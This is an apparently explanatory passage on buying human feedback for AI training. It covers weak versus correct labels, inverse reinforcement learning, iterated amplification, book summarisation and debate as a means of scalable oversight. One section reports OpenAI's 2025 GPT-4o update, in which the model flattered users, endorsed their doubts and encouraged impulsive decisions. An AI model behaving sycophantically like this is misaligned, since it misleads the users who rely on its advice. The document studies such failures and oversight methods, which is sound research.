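- Mixed, from $256 to $512: buy many weak labels and some correct ones.
- Quality-dominant, from $1,024: buy only correct labels.

When the budget is very small, the student model needs more examples, even if their labels are weak. Weak labels are right often enough to improve it, and $64 buys 640 of them. After about a thousand, the student has learned most of what it can from weak labels, and the next dollar is better spent on a correct one. Once the developer can afford enough correct labels for the student to learn the whole task, adding weak labels no longer helps.

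The next table shows the percentage of correct answers on three of the tasks, where guessing would give 50%. The second column gives the share of weak labels that worked best for the methods in the third and fourth columns.

| Budget | Weak labels, as a share of all labels | Basic method | With a two-example prompt | With uncertainty sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60 | 63 | 60 |
| $65 | 100% | 70 | 75 | 70 |
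| $257 | 90% | 77 | 77 | 79 |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82 | 84 | 82 |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87 | 88 | 87 |

These shares refer to the number of labels, and the money is divided quite differently. With a budget of $257, 90% weak labels means roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 correct ones, so about half the money goes on each kind. With $1,025, the weak labels take only about 4% of the budget. The boundary of the quality-dominant regime is therefore not very sharp, and a developer near it loses little by leaving out the weak labels.

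With a budget of $257, the basic method reached 77% accuracy using a mixture of weak and correct labels, but could have reached at most 63% using only correct labels. Mallen and Belrose also ran the calculation with weak labels at $0.50 each, and the best accuracy for the same budget was then 63%. Buying only correct labels was an option at either weak-label price, so it can't have given a higher accuracy than that.

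In the fourth column, each question came with two worked examples in the prompt. This raised accuracy by up to 5 percentage points and cost almost nothing. The examples had weak labels, but errors in these hardly affected the results, whereas the labels used for training did have to be good. The examples probably help by indicating the kind of task, so that the model needs less training to find the relevant knowledge. Using examples in the prompt without any training gave 58% accuracy for $5, the best result at that budget, but spending more did not improve it.

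After the student had trained on the weak labels, uncertainty sampling chose which questions would get correct ones. It gained 2 points, which is within the margin of error, at a budget of $257, and nothing at most other budgets. It also requires the developer to pause training while people label the questions. The confidence reward that had worked well for GPT-4 did not help much here, as other researchers had also found with smaller models.

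Mallen and Belrose found that larger models needed fewer correct labels on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, when the weak labels were 70.2% accurate. Even 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out Llama-3 8B's knowledge, but 256 brought out most of Llama-3 70B's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with about ten, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepted, so a mixed regime never appeared. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence, because GPT-4o-mini's further training may have made exam questions especially easy for it and OpenAI's service may use optimisations that they could not match. If the pattern holds, the best mix of labels will change as models improve.

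The dollar figures don't show what a real project should spend. The "expensive" labels were the published answers to benchmark questions about common sense and everyday situations, which most adults could answer in seconds, so none took hours of expert work. The weak labels were not really cheap either, because the model that produced them had first trained on 8,000 correct labels, which would have cost $8,000 at the assumed price. The model's mistakes also may not resemble those of hurried people, who tend to be misled by the same things as each other.

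The price ratio also matters. A lawyer's three-hour judgement can cost over a thousand times as much as a quick comparison, rather than ten times. At that ratio, a developer would probably stay with cheap labels for longer, but those labels would also be much worse, because a two-minute reading of a contract may miss everything important. Mallen and Belrose also say their benchmarks were not reliable enough to study accuracy above 99%, where good labels might matter more.

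*LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) compares human labels with cheap ones from a language model. The researchers trained four text classifiers on either 1,497 tweets labelled by people or tweets labelled by the model. They measured performance by F1, a score that falls when a classifier misses relevant tweets or raises false alarms. With equal numbers of labels, classifiers trained on human labels scored 2.9 to 3.3 percentage points higher. With 11,451 machine labels, more than seven times as many, the gap shrank to between 1.1 and 2.3 points.

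The machine labels cost less than $0.70 in total. The human labels would have cost about $390, at half a minute per tweet and $31 an hour, so it would be reasonable for anyone without that money to accept the lower score. Mallen and Belrose's results suggest using a mixture of the two for a budget in between, but this comparison did not include one.

### When a popular update was a bad one

In these experiments, the expensive labels were correct by definition and nobody ignored them. OpenAI had to weigh cheap and expensive judgements against each other in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model told people what they wanted to hear, a habit researchers call sycophancy. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing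 it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. Training already combined several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The update added another, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This is about as cheap as human feedback gets, because users give it for free. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's first explanation of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

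The signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It first attributed the mistake to focusing too much on short-term feedback. A user who hears that her business plan is brilliant may press thumbs-up at once and only learn months later that the advice was bad.

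More votes would not have corrected this error, because users shared it. The tests before release had the same weakness. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, their preferences between answers and how much they used it. The results looked good, but they came from the same sort of quick reaction that had helped cause the problem. None of OpenAI's other pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy.

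OpenAI did have some slower judgements from expert testers, who spent a lot of time with each new model. Some of them reported that this one's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, and they had no figures to weigh against the users' approval. OpenAI released the update because users liked it, and later said this was the wrong decision.

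How much the thumbs data contributed to the sycophancy is uncertain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations, which sometimes made the sycophancy worse. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, and OpenAI did not report what would have happened without the thumbs data.

In the lecture example, a few fact-checks could correct thousands of quick scores because their role in the calculation was fixed. OpenAI had no such rule for weighing its experts' doubts, so the people in charge had to decide how much a vague unease should count against many satisfied users. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over such doubts even when the user tests look good. That should catch more problems of this kind, but a few testers can be wrong too, so the company will sometimes delay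 a good model.

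## Inverse reinforcement learning: what demonstrations leave undetermined

A user may press thumbs-up on a flattering answer that she would not want on reflection. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) always faces this gap between actions and preferences, because it tries to infer what people want from what they do. It is attractive because data on behaviour often costs little to collect. People drive to work anyway, but they rarely compare pairs of driving clips unless someone pays them.

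### From behaviour to a reward

The learner starts with a record of the situations a person was in and the actions she took. It also needs an assumption about how she chooses, since an action reveals a preference only if preferences influenced it. It then calculates how probable each candidate reward makes the recorded actions, and favours the candidates that make them most probable.

The usual assumption about choice is Boltzmann rationality, which says that people choose better actions more often:

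P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b)), summed over every available action b

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect if she takes action a in situation s and acts as well as possible afterwards. As with raters, β measures how reliably she picks the best option. With only two actions, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry formula applied to the difference in their Q values, so IRL in effect treats every action as a choice among the available actions.

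Suppose a woman can walk home by a road in 6 minutes or through a park in 10. One candidate reward takes off a point for each minute and counts nothing else. The other also adds 6 points for the trees in the park. With β = 0.5, she would choose the park 12% of the time under the first and 73% of the time under the second. If both seemed equally likely beforehand, one walk through the park raises the probability of the second to 86%, and three such walks in total raise it to 99.6%.

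A learner's conclusion from a few walks depends on how it assumes the walker chooses her route. *Data for IRL*, a summary of a summer research project, discusses someone who takes the longer route because she doesn't know the shortcut exists. A learner that assumes she knows about it will infer a false reason for the detour, such as a love of trees, and every further walk will make it more confident in that reason.

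### How many demonstrations it takes to copy someone

A learner that only has to perform as well as the person needs a limited number of demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe each situation by k features with values between 0 and 1, such as whether a car is in the middle lane. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of these features, with weights small enough that no step is worth more than one point.

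A policy's expected total reward then depends only on the weights and on how much of each feature it accumulates. If the learner spends as much time in each lane and collides as often as the expert, it earns the same reward as the expert whatever the weights are. The algorithm looks for the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then trains a new policy for those weights, and repeats both steps until the margin is small.

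Abbeel and Ng proved that this number of demonstrations, m, is enough:

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

ε is the largest acceptable shortfall in total reward, and δ is the acceptable risk of exceeding it. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward one step later worth γ times as much. No policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ) in total, so ε(1 − γ) is the shortfall as a share of that maximum.

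For a shortfall of 10%, a risk of 5% and 15 features, as in their driving experiment, the formula gives about 19,200 demonstrations, which would take 640 hours at two minutes each. Halving the shortfall quadruples the number of demonstrations, while doubling the number of features slightly more than doubles it.

The bound covers the worst case, and the experiments needed far fewer demonstrations. One of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, including one that hit as many other cars as possible. One drive per style was enough for the learner to produce recognisably similar driving. This evidence is fairly informal, because there was no true reward to score the results against and the researchers inspected the policies from 30 rounds of training and picked one themselves.

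The guarantee also doesn't cover the weights. In one style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars. The learner copied this well, but its weights gave a slight reward for collisions and penalised the right lane almost twice as heavily as the left. These weights do no harm as long as the learner only drives on the same road in the same way. But in a different situation, or if the learner is meant to do better than the driver, wrong weights could lead it to do something she would hate.

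### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Unlimited demonstrations would not necessarily fix the weights. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the rewards under which a given policy is the best one, and found that there are usually a great many. A reward fits if the person could never gain by taking a different action first and then carrying on as before. Brown University (2024) lecture notes give the condition, which can be written as

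P_π V ≥ P_a V for every action a, where V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R

R lists the reward in each situation, and V lists the total reward the person can expect from that situation onward if she behaves as observed. Multiplying V by P_π gives its expected value after her usual action, and multiplying by P_a gives it after action a. I is the identity matrix. If every reward is zero, both sides are zero, so the condition holds whatever she does.

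Ng and Russell suggested choosing, from the rewards that fit the demonstrations, one under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. They called this a heuristic. It gives a definite answer, but the demonstrations provide no evidence that the person's real reward has this property.

Noisy behaviour reveals more about a person's reward, because it shows how strongly she prefers one action to another. But *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch) proves that it still leaves much of the reward undetermined. Suppose she has 4 possible actions in each of 100 situations, so her reward consists of 400 numbers. Her policy gives 4 probabilities in each situation, but they must add up to 1, so it provides only 300 independent facts and leaves 100 of the reward's numbers free to take any value.

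Demonstrations don't show whether an action is rewarding in itself or because of what it leads to. Suppose a student chooses each evening between studying and watching television. Let x be how much more she enjoys studying than watching television (negative if she enjoys it less), and y the value to her of the better exam result it brings. With β = 1, we can infer only the sum x + y from her choices. If she studies on 73% of evenings, the sum is 1. She might enjoy studying more than television and not care about the exam (x = 1, y = 0), or enjoy it less but care a lot about the exam (x = −2, y = 3). Observing her make the same choice on more evenings would not distinguish between these explanations.

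### Splitting behaviour into goals and errors

These results assume that the learner knows how the person chooses. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption. They divide a person into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into actions, including mistaken ones. The learner has to infer both from the person's actions alone. They also suppose that the learner already predicts those actions perfectly, so more observation can't help.

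Consider Anna, who always takes tea from a machine that also serves coffee. The table gives three accounts of her that fit equally well.

| Account of Anna | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | How she chooses | What a helpful machine should serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the higher reward | Tea |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the lower reward | Coffee |
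| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever the rewards are | Either |

Nothing in Anna's behaviour rules out the anti-rational account, absurd as it seems. Any other reward can also be made to fit her behaviour, because one can always define a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed actions. A machine that tried to help Anna without assuming anything about her planner could therefore do a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result that, whatever policy the machine follows, its loss under some possible reward is at least half the worst possible loss.

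Scientists often prefer the simplest of several theories that fit the data equally well, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't help here. They measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A short calculation derives Anna's behaviour from any account that fits, so no such account can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. A program can produce any of the three accounts in the table from a description of the behaviour and a few more lines of code, so all three are about as simple as an account that fits can be.

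The accounts people normally give of each other are probably longer. Suppose Anna also drinks coffee at midnight before early starts and regrets it the next day. Most people would say that she wants to sleep but gives in to temptation. A program for this account has to specify how strong the temptation is at each hour and how much she values sleep. It is simpler to say that Anna wants to do exactly what she does, including drinking coffee at midnight. A machine that used the simpler account would help her stay awake.

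Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the odd accounts are close to the simplest possible, provided the programming language is reasonable. They don't prove that the sensible account is more complex, but they give several reasons to expect it. One is that biases are detailed; for example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements of what is rational also differ between cultures, between people and even within one person. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule without finding one.

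The argument about opposite rewards doesn't depend on this conjecture. For any account, there is an almost equally simple one in which the person has the opposite reward and pursues it in the opposite way. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish what Anna wants from what she most wants to avoid.

The weak assumption that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want is enough to exclude the mirror image. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because observation alone can't supply them. They point out that people often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so people must already share some of these assumptions. A learner could also ask Anna about the coffee. Her answer is still behaviour, and the learner has to assume that saying "I regret it" is evidence against her having wanted the coffee, but few people would object to that assumption.

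### Modelling known biases

A learner that uses the Boltzmann formula interprets repeated mistakes of the same kind as a preference, which skews its inferences. If psychologists already know how people go wrong, the learner can build that knowledge into its model of choice. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this by inferring a person's preferences together with biases such as hyperbolic discounting.

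In hyperbolic discounting, a reward loses value quickly over the first few days of waiting and more slowly afterwards. A common formula divides the reward by 1 + cd, where d is the delay in days and c is a constant for the person. Someone with c = 0.2 values $110 tomorrow at about $92 today, so she prefers to take $100 now. If both payments are 30 days further away, the $110 is worth about $15.30 to her and the $100 about $14.30, so she prefers to wait for the $110. A learner that doesn't model this bias would have trouble explaining why she switches to the $100 a month later, while one that does can treat the switch as a known kind of error.

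A known bias can even make behaviour more informative. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with a dangerous hole on the way to two rewards. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her behaviour doesn't show which reward she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one, which reveals her preference.

The extra input is a correct theory of the bias and its strength, and a wrong theory can be worse than none. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, describe a graduate student who allows a month for a paper that she expects to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A learner that explains her behaviour by hyperbolic discounting may conclude that she enjoys writing late at night. It might then delete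 the paper so that she can write it again.

### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the biases instead of assuming them. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator moving around small grids in which seven squares carried a reward or penalty. Some demonstrators were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and others misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of the 12 kinds also made random errors. For each kind, the learner received 8,000 policies, each showing what the demonstrator would do from every position in one grid.

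In the first method, the learner had access to the rewards in 7,000 of the grids. It trained a neural network to reproduce the demonstrator's actions from those rewards. With the network fixed, it then adjusted its estimates of the rewards in the other 1,000 grids until the network's actions matched the demonstrator's. In the second method, the learner had access to none of the rewards. It first trained a network to plan like a perfectly rational agent, then adjusted the network and its reward estimates together.

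The table shows how much reward an agent collected when it planned with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum and averaged over the 12 demonstrators.

| How the learner modelled the demonstrator | Reward collected |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect choices | 67.0% |
| Assumed Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Learned from 7,000 grids with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned without known rewards, starting from a rational planner | 85–86% |
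| Learned without known rewards or a rational starting point | under 3% |

Learning the biases worked better than either fixed assumption, but only when the learner also had known rewards or a rational starting point, neither of which came from the behaviour itself. Versions without either inferred useless rewards, yet one of them predicted behaviour best. After the walls had moved, it correctly predicted 72% of the perfectly rational demonstrator's actions, compared with about 63% for the versions with a rational starting point. This showed the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described in a working system. A developer who compared the versions only on how well they predicted behaviour would have chosen one that had learned almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted.

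The neural network also introduced errors of its own. When the demonstrator was perfectly rational, an exact planning calculation recovered 98% of the reward, while the two learning methods recovered 86% to 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Their figures suggest that the systematic biases in this test were fairly mild. The exact calculation assumed nearly rational behaviour, yet it recovered 87% to 99% of the reward for biased demonstrators who made no random errors, probably because most of them still ended up at the best square. Random errors did far more damage, and in two cases reduced the share of reward recovered to about 9%.

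The first method avoids assuming that people are rational, but it requires someone to know what the person wanted in thousands of tasks. If people could reliably state their goals that often, there would be less need to infer them. Both methods also assume that a person plans in the same way in every task, but someone who drives cautiously may invest recklessly. All the demonstrators were simulated, and they supplied an action for every square of 8,000 grids, which no real person would do.

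### Watching people in different circumstances

Changing the circumstances can distinguish between rewards that fit equally well in one setting. If the student's exam is cancelled, studying no longer brings y, and her choices depend on x alone. If she enjoys studying (x = 1), she will still study on 73% of evenings. If she dislikes it (x = −2), she will study on only 12%. The learner can therefore infer x from how often she studies, then work out y, because it already knows from the earlier evenings that x + y = 1.

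Cao and colleagues proved more generally that observing behaviour under two sufficiently different sets of consequences, or two different discount factors, determines the reward up to an added constant, which doesn't affect what the person does. They contrast this with an earlier result for rewards that depend only on the situation. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) showed that demonstrations in several suitably chosen environments determine such a reward up to its scale and an added constant.

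The two environments have to differ enough to separate x from y. Suppose that instead of being cancelled, the exam counts for 10% less. The student's choices then reveal x + 0.9y, and the learner has to work out y from a difference of 0.1y. An error of 0.1 in measuring either sum changes the estimate of y by a whole point. Small changes in circumstances therefore require a lot of data, while large ones, such as cancelling exams or closing roads, may be impractical or unethical to arrange just to find out what people value.

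The result by Cao and colleagues also assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational with a known β and that her reward is the same in both environments. It doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, whose odd accounts can fit behaviour in any number of environments. If Anna chooses tea from every machine in the city, the learner can reject the idea that she always presses the left-hand button, but not the idea that she hates tea and always chooses what she hates.

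### Adding other kinds of feedback

Demonstrations mostly show good behaviour, so they reveal little about situations that a competent person avoids. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) combines demonstrations with comparisons, ratings and stops, in which a supervisor interrupts the agent. Each kind of feedback has its own formula for how probable it is under a given reward. For example, the chance of a stop increases as the agent's mistakes accumulate. The learner then looks for rewards that make all of the feedback probable and tracks its uncertainty about each one.

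In the small grid worlds, the learner received one demonstration, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 opportunities for a stop. Baur and colleagues scored the resulting policies on a scale where 0 means random behaviour and 100 means about as good as training on the true reward. In a grid containing a trap, the policy trained on the demonstration alone scored 46.5, and the policy trained on all four kinds of feedback scored 95.3. But in a simulated moon landing, training on 32 demonstrations alone gave a score of 115.7, compared with 93.5 for all the feedback together.

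Part of the gain came from having more feedback. When Baur and colleagues kept the total number of judgements equal, combining kinds of feedback matched or beat the best single kind on the control tasks, but in the grids one informative kind often did better than a mixture with few judgements of each kind. The learner could also perform well without finding the true reward. In a grid with a cliff, the combined policy scored a perfect 100, but the learned reward was still 0.48 away from the true one, on a measure where equivalent rewards score 0 and unrelated rewards score about 0.71.

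The method needs a correct formula for each kind of feedback. When Baur and colleagues made the comparisons, ratings or stops less reliable than the learner assumed, the combined system kept at least 90% of its performance in the two grids they discuss. When they did the same to the demonstrations, it kept only 38% in one grid and 50% in the other. These are averages over ten runs, with wide margins of error, but they suggest that a wrong assumption about how people act can greatly reduce performance even when other feedback is available.

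The feedback in these tests was simulated, and all of it reflected a single underlying reward. Real feedback often doesn't, as OpenAI found when its users and expert testers disagreed about the same model. Different kinds of feedback from one person may also share the same mistake. The woman who doesn't know about the road will walk through the park, rate the park route highly and see no reason to stop a robot that takes it. A comparison can help if it shows her something she would never have demonstrated. If the robot takes her home by the road one evening, she can say which walk she prefers, and her answer will show whether she cared about the trees.

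## Iterated amplification and debate: where human time is spent

A person can compare two outcomes only if she can tell which is better. She probably can't do this for two designs for a city's transit system, because the results take years to appear and depend on thousands of details. She can't demonstrate the right choice either. Iterated amplification and debate try to build a training signal for such tasks from judgements that people can make. In both, a person looks at only a small part of the problem, and the amount of human time needed depends on how small that part can be and how many parts she has to see.

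### The amplification loop

In the scheme that Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, a person, H, works with a model, X, whose answers are random at first. To compare two transit designs, she might ask copies of X which would cost less, which would serve passengers better, and what could go wrong with each. She then weighs the answers and reaches a verdict. Another model, H′, learns to do her part of the work, which is choosing the subquestions and combining the answers. Four processes run at the same time:

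1. The person answers sample questions with X's help, while software records each subquestion, each answer and her conclusion.
2. H′ trains on these records to predict what she would ask and conclude.
3. H′ and X together answer many more questions without her.
4. X trains to give the same answers in one step.

The fourth process is distillation. Early on, X's answers are useless, so the person can answer only what she could answer alone. X learns to answer those questions, which lets her answer slightly harder ones with its help, and X then learns those too. In the end, X should give roughly the answers that a very large team of copies of her would reach together.

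Only the first process uses human labour. H′ should need far fewer examples than X, because splitting a question and combining the answers is easier than solving it outright. But the person can't do all her work at the start, because X's subanswers change as it improves, and H′ has to learn how she would respond to the new ones. The method therefore still needs on-policy feedback, though only for her part of the work. She also supplies the value judgements, such as how much extra cost a shorter journey is worth.

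Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five artificial problems, with a hand-written program in place of the person. One problem is like a room with 64 chairs, each holding a card that names the chair to move to next. The question might be where someone who starts in chair 7 will be after 20 moves. The program asks X where they will be after 10 moves. If the answer is chair 31, the program asks where someone who starts in chair 31 will be after 10 moves, and gives X's reply as the final answer without following any of the moves itself. The table shows how often the experiments called on the program for each problem.

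| Problem | Question | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of one variable in a chain of 64 definitions? | 6,000 |
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after repeated moves? | 7,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of all entries matching a pattern add up to? | 10,000 |
| Union find | What is the label of the group containing a given point? | 20,000 |
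| Shortest path | How many links separate two points in a network? | 24,000 |

Iterated amplification learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computing per question. That model needed tens of millions of correct answers. If a person needed five minutes for each item, 24,000 decompositions would take 2,000 hours and cost about $62,000 at $31 an hour. Ten million correct answers would cost about $26 million at the same rate.

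The comparison shows that learning to split a problem can take far fewer examples than learning to solve it. It didn't test whether people can split real problems well, because a program that always had a correct method did the splitting. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this limit and expect realistic tasks to need many more examples.

### A tree of 364 questions

Suppose a hard question needs three subquestions, each of those needs three more, and so on for five levels. The total is

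1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 questions

At five minutes each, people would need about 30 hours to answer all the questions in the tree. With amplification, a person spends five minutes on the top question, and X answers the three subquestions directly. The 2,000 hours in the last example would cover 24,000 such steps but only about 66 trees answered entirely by people, far too few to train a model on. A sixth level would triple the time people need without X to about 91 hours, while a person working with X would still need five minutes.

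The saving depends on X's subanswers being right. If each of the 364 answers fails independently 1% of the time, and any failure spoils the result, the share of sound trees is

0.99^364 ≈ 2.6%

With a sixth level, it falls to about 1 in 59,000. For half of the trees to be sound, the error rate has to be below 0.19% with five levels and about 0.06% with six. Each extra level therefore cuts the allowable error rate to about a third, even though the questions are no harder.

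A developer could spend the 2,000 hours having one person do each of 24,000 steps, or having three people vote on each of 8,000 steps. If people err independently 1% of the time, the majority is wrong only 0.03% of the time. If every step in the tree has that lower error rate, the chance of a sound result rises from 2.6% to about 90%.

But X also makes its own mistakes when it has seen too few examples. If it would get 2% of questions wrong even after training on perfect answers, fewer than one tree in a thousand would be sound, and voting would be a waste of money. It would be better to buy more examples until X's own error rate falls to about that of its training answers. After that, the quality of those answers matters more, especially where people make consistent mistakes, which X will learn and repeat throughout the tree.

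The assumption that any failure spoils the result is also pessimistic. Suppose the three subquestions are independent ways of finding the same answer, and the person goes with the majority. At least two of the three then have to fail to mislead her. If she herself also makes a mistake 1% of the time, the error rate at the top stays just over 1%, however many levels there are. So a 1% error rate can ruin the result or barely affect it, depending on how much the conclusion relies on each subanswer.

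### Summarising whole books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried a version of this with real people. A program divided each book into about 200 passages of roughly 450 words. The model, a version of GPT-3, summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. Paid labellers wrote sample summaries and compared the model's attempts at every level.

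Wu and colleagues' book-summarisation experiment tests whether people can supervise a long task in pieces, with a model doing the lower levels. People didn't split the book, and the researchers didn't distil the process into a model that summarises a book in one step.

Splitting books into pieces saved a great deal of time per label. Labellers needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour to write a summary, together more than 50 times as long as a single task in the tree. In the time they took to produce about 100,000 labels on pieces, they could have written summaries of at most 2,000 books.

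Splitting the work saved human time only because the model wrote the lower summaries. A labeller took about 6.5 minutes to read a passage and summarise it, so people would have needed nearly 22 hours for 200 passages. The roughly 20 summaries at the next level would have added three to five hours. The total is about twice as long as a person would take to read the book and summarise it directly.

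The labellers' time was also more useful on some kinds of label than on others. They usually compared three summaries of the same passage in pairs, so they read the passage only once, and each comparison took about 1.8 minutes. At summarising passages, a model trained on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 written summaries. With twice as many labels of each kind, the model trained partly on comparisons was clearly better. A comparison gives at most one bit of information and a written summary may give thousands, so information per label was a poor guide to how useful the labels were.

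For the final test, Wu and colleagues used 40 popular books published in 2020, which the model had not seen in training. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5. On average the model's summaries were much worse than the labellers', and they often read like lists of events.

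Ratings were lower for whole books than for any of the separate tasks, as expected if errors build up. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand for a dance. The model was given only that passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. Labellers at the next level couldn't correct this mistake because they compared each summary only with the summaries below it, not with the book. Splitting a book also loses themes that appear faintly throughout it, such as a slowly growing resentment, if no chapter summary has room for them.

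The labels got worse higher up the tree, which the calculation with 364 questions leaves out. Labellers agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Training at higher levels before the lower summaries were good therefore meant spending labellers' time on noisy judgements.

Most of the benefit came from labels near the bottom of the tree. A model trained only on the first 10 to 13 passages of each book and the summary that combined them did about as well on whole books as one trained at all levels. The last large model trained on the full tree was worse than its predecessor. Wu and colleagues could not explain this and did not rule out a bug.

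These models could read only about 2,000 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, at a time. Newer models can read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need it split into parts. But a person who wants to check a summary of the novel still needs 12 hours to read the book.

### Debate: checking a single step

Amplification builds an answer from parts and relies on each being correct. In debate, a second model looks for a part that is wrong, and a person judges only that part. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One model writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first model defends the function step by step, until the disagreement comes down to which version of a software library the company uses. A person can look that up quickly without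 reading the program. Developers then train both models to win by rewarding the winner.

Debate can save an attorney from spending three hours checking a whole contract. The opposing model picks one clause to challenge, and she reads only that clause. If the contract is wrong, the opponent only has to point to one bad clause, and if it is right, any clause the opponent picks will pass. Her work therefore doesn't grow with the length of the contract.

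Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, turned this into a theorem. Suppose a procedure with T steps would give the right answer, and some of its steps ask for a human judgement on a text of length l. Then there is a debate that the honest side always wins, in which

- the honest debater's work is O(T log T),
- the judge's work is O(l log T), and
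- the number of human judgements is O(1).

O(…) means "at most a constant multiple of", so O(1) is at most a fixed number, however long the procedure is. One debater writes out every step, the other points to a step that contains a mistake, and the judge checks that step. The honest side wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The same holds if the debater must first come up with the plan, as long as it also writes out a justification that a person could check step by step.

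During training, the debaters use what they have learned about people to predict human judgements, and only the judge's final check needs a real person. When the trained model is in use, nobody has to judge, and users trust its answer unless the opposing model objects.

People's judgements vary, so a second theorem covers cases where judgements are probabilistic. Suppose a debater reviewing research on caffeine and learning leaves out a study because its method is flawed. The debater has to state the probability that a person would agree that the method is flawed, say 75%. If the opponent objects, a sample of people judge the study, and the debater wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

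Small errors in such probabilities can add up over a long procedure, so the theorem requires a limit on how sensitive the conclusion is to them. If changing every probability by at most δ never changes the probability of the final answer by more than Kδ, the debate needs on the order of K² human judgements. The honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises this figure.

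In the tree where all 364 answers have to be right, K can be as large as 364, and K² is about 132,000, so checking every answer would take fewer human judgements. Even ignoring constants, the debate saves human judgements only if K is below about 19, the square root of 364. Like amplification, debate helps only when the conclusion doesn't rely heavily on every step.

The constants are enormous too. In the published protocol, the judge draws 192d² log 100 samples, where d is 150K rounded up. With K = 1, that is about 20 million human judgements to settle one objection, because the judge must detect an error of 1/600 in a probability. A cruder check would need far fewer judgements, since a few dozen people are enough to tell 75% from 50%, but the guarantee would not cover it. The Lean version of the proof, which a computer has checked, has different constants. The theorem is about how the number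 of judgements grows with the length of the task, and a developer can't use it to set a budget.

It also relies on three assumptions that may fail in practice. The debaters have to predict human judgements very accurately. The human judgements have to be right, or at least right on average in the way the procedure needs. If most people share a mistake, the honest debater can't win by pointing it out. And one debater has to write out the whole argument in steps a person could check.

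*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why the last assumption is hard to meet. A model may reach an answer through a short chain of reasoning that only another model could follow, and the version a person could follow may be too long for any model to write out.

A later result counts how much of a debate the judge has to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure this in bits and prove that a logarithmic number is enough for every problem that debate can settle efficiently. If a circuit of s logical gates computes the answer, the judge needs at most

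log₂ s + 3 bits

For a circuit with a million gates, the judge reads about 23 bits. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other names a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads that gate's number, which takes 20 bits, then its output and two inputs, which take one bit each. No debate can do much better, because a judge must read at least log₂ n bits for any question whose answer depends on all n bits of the input.

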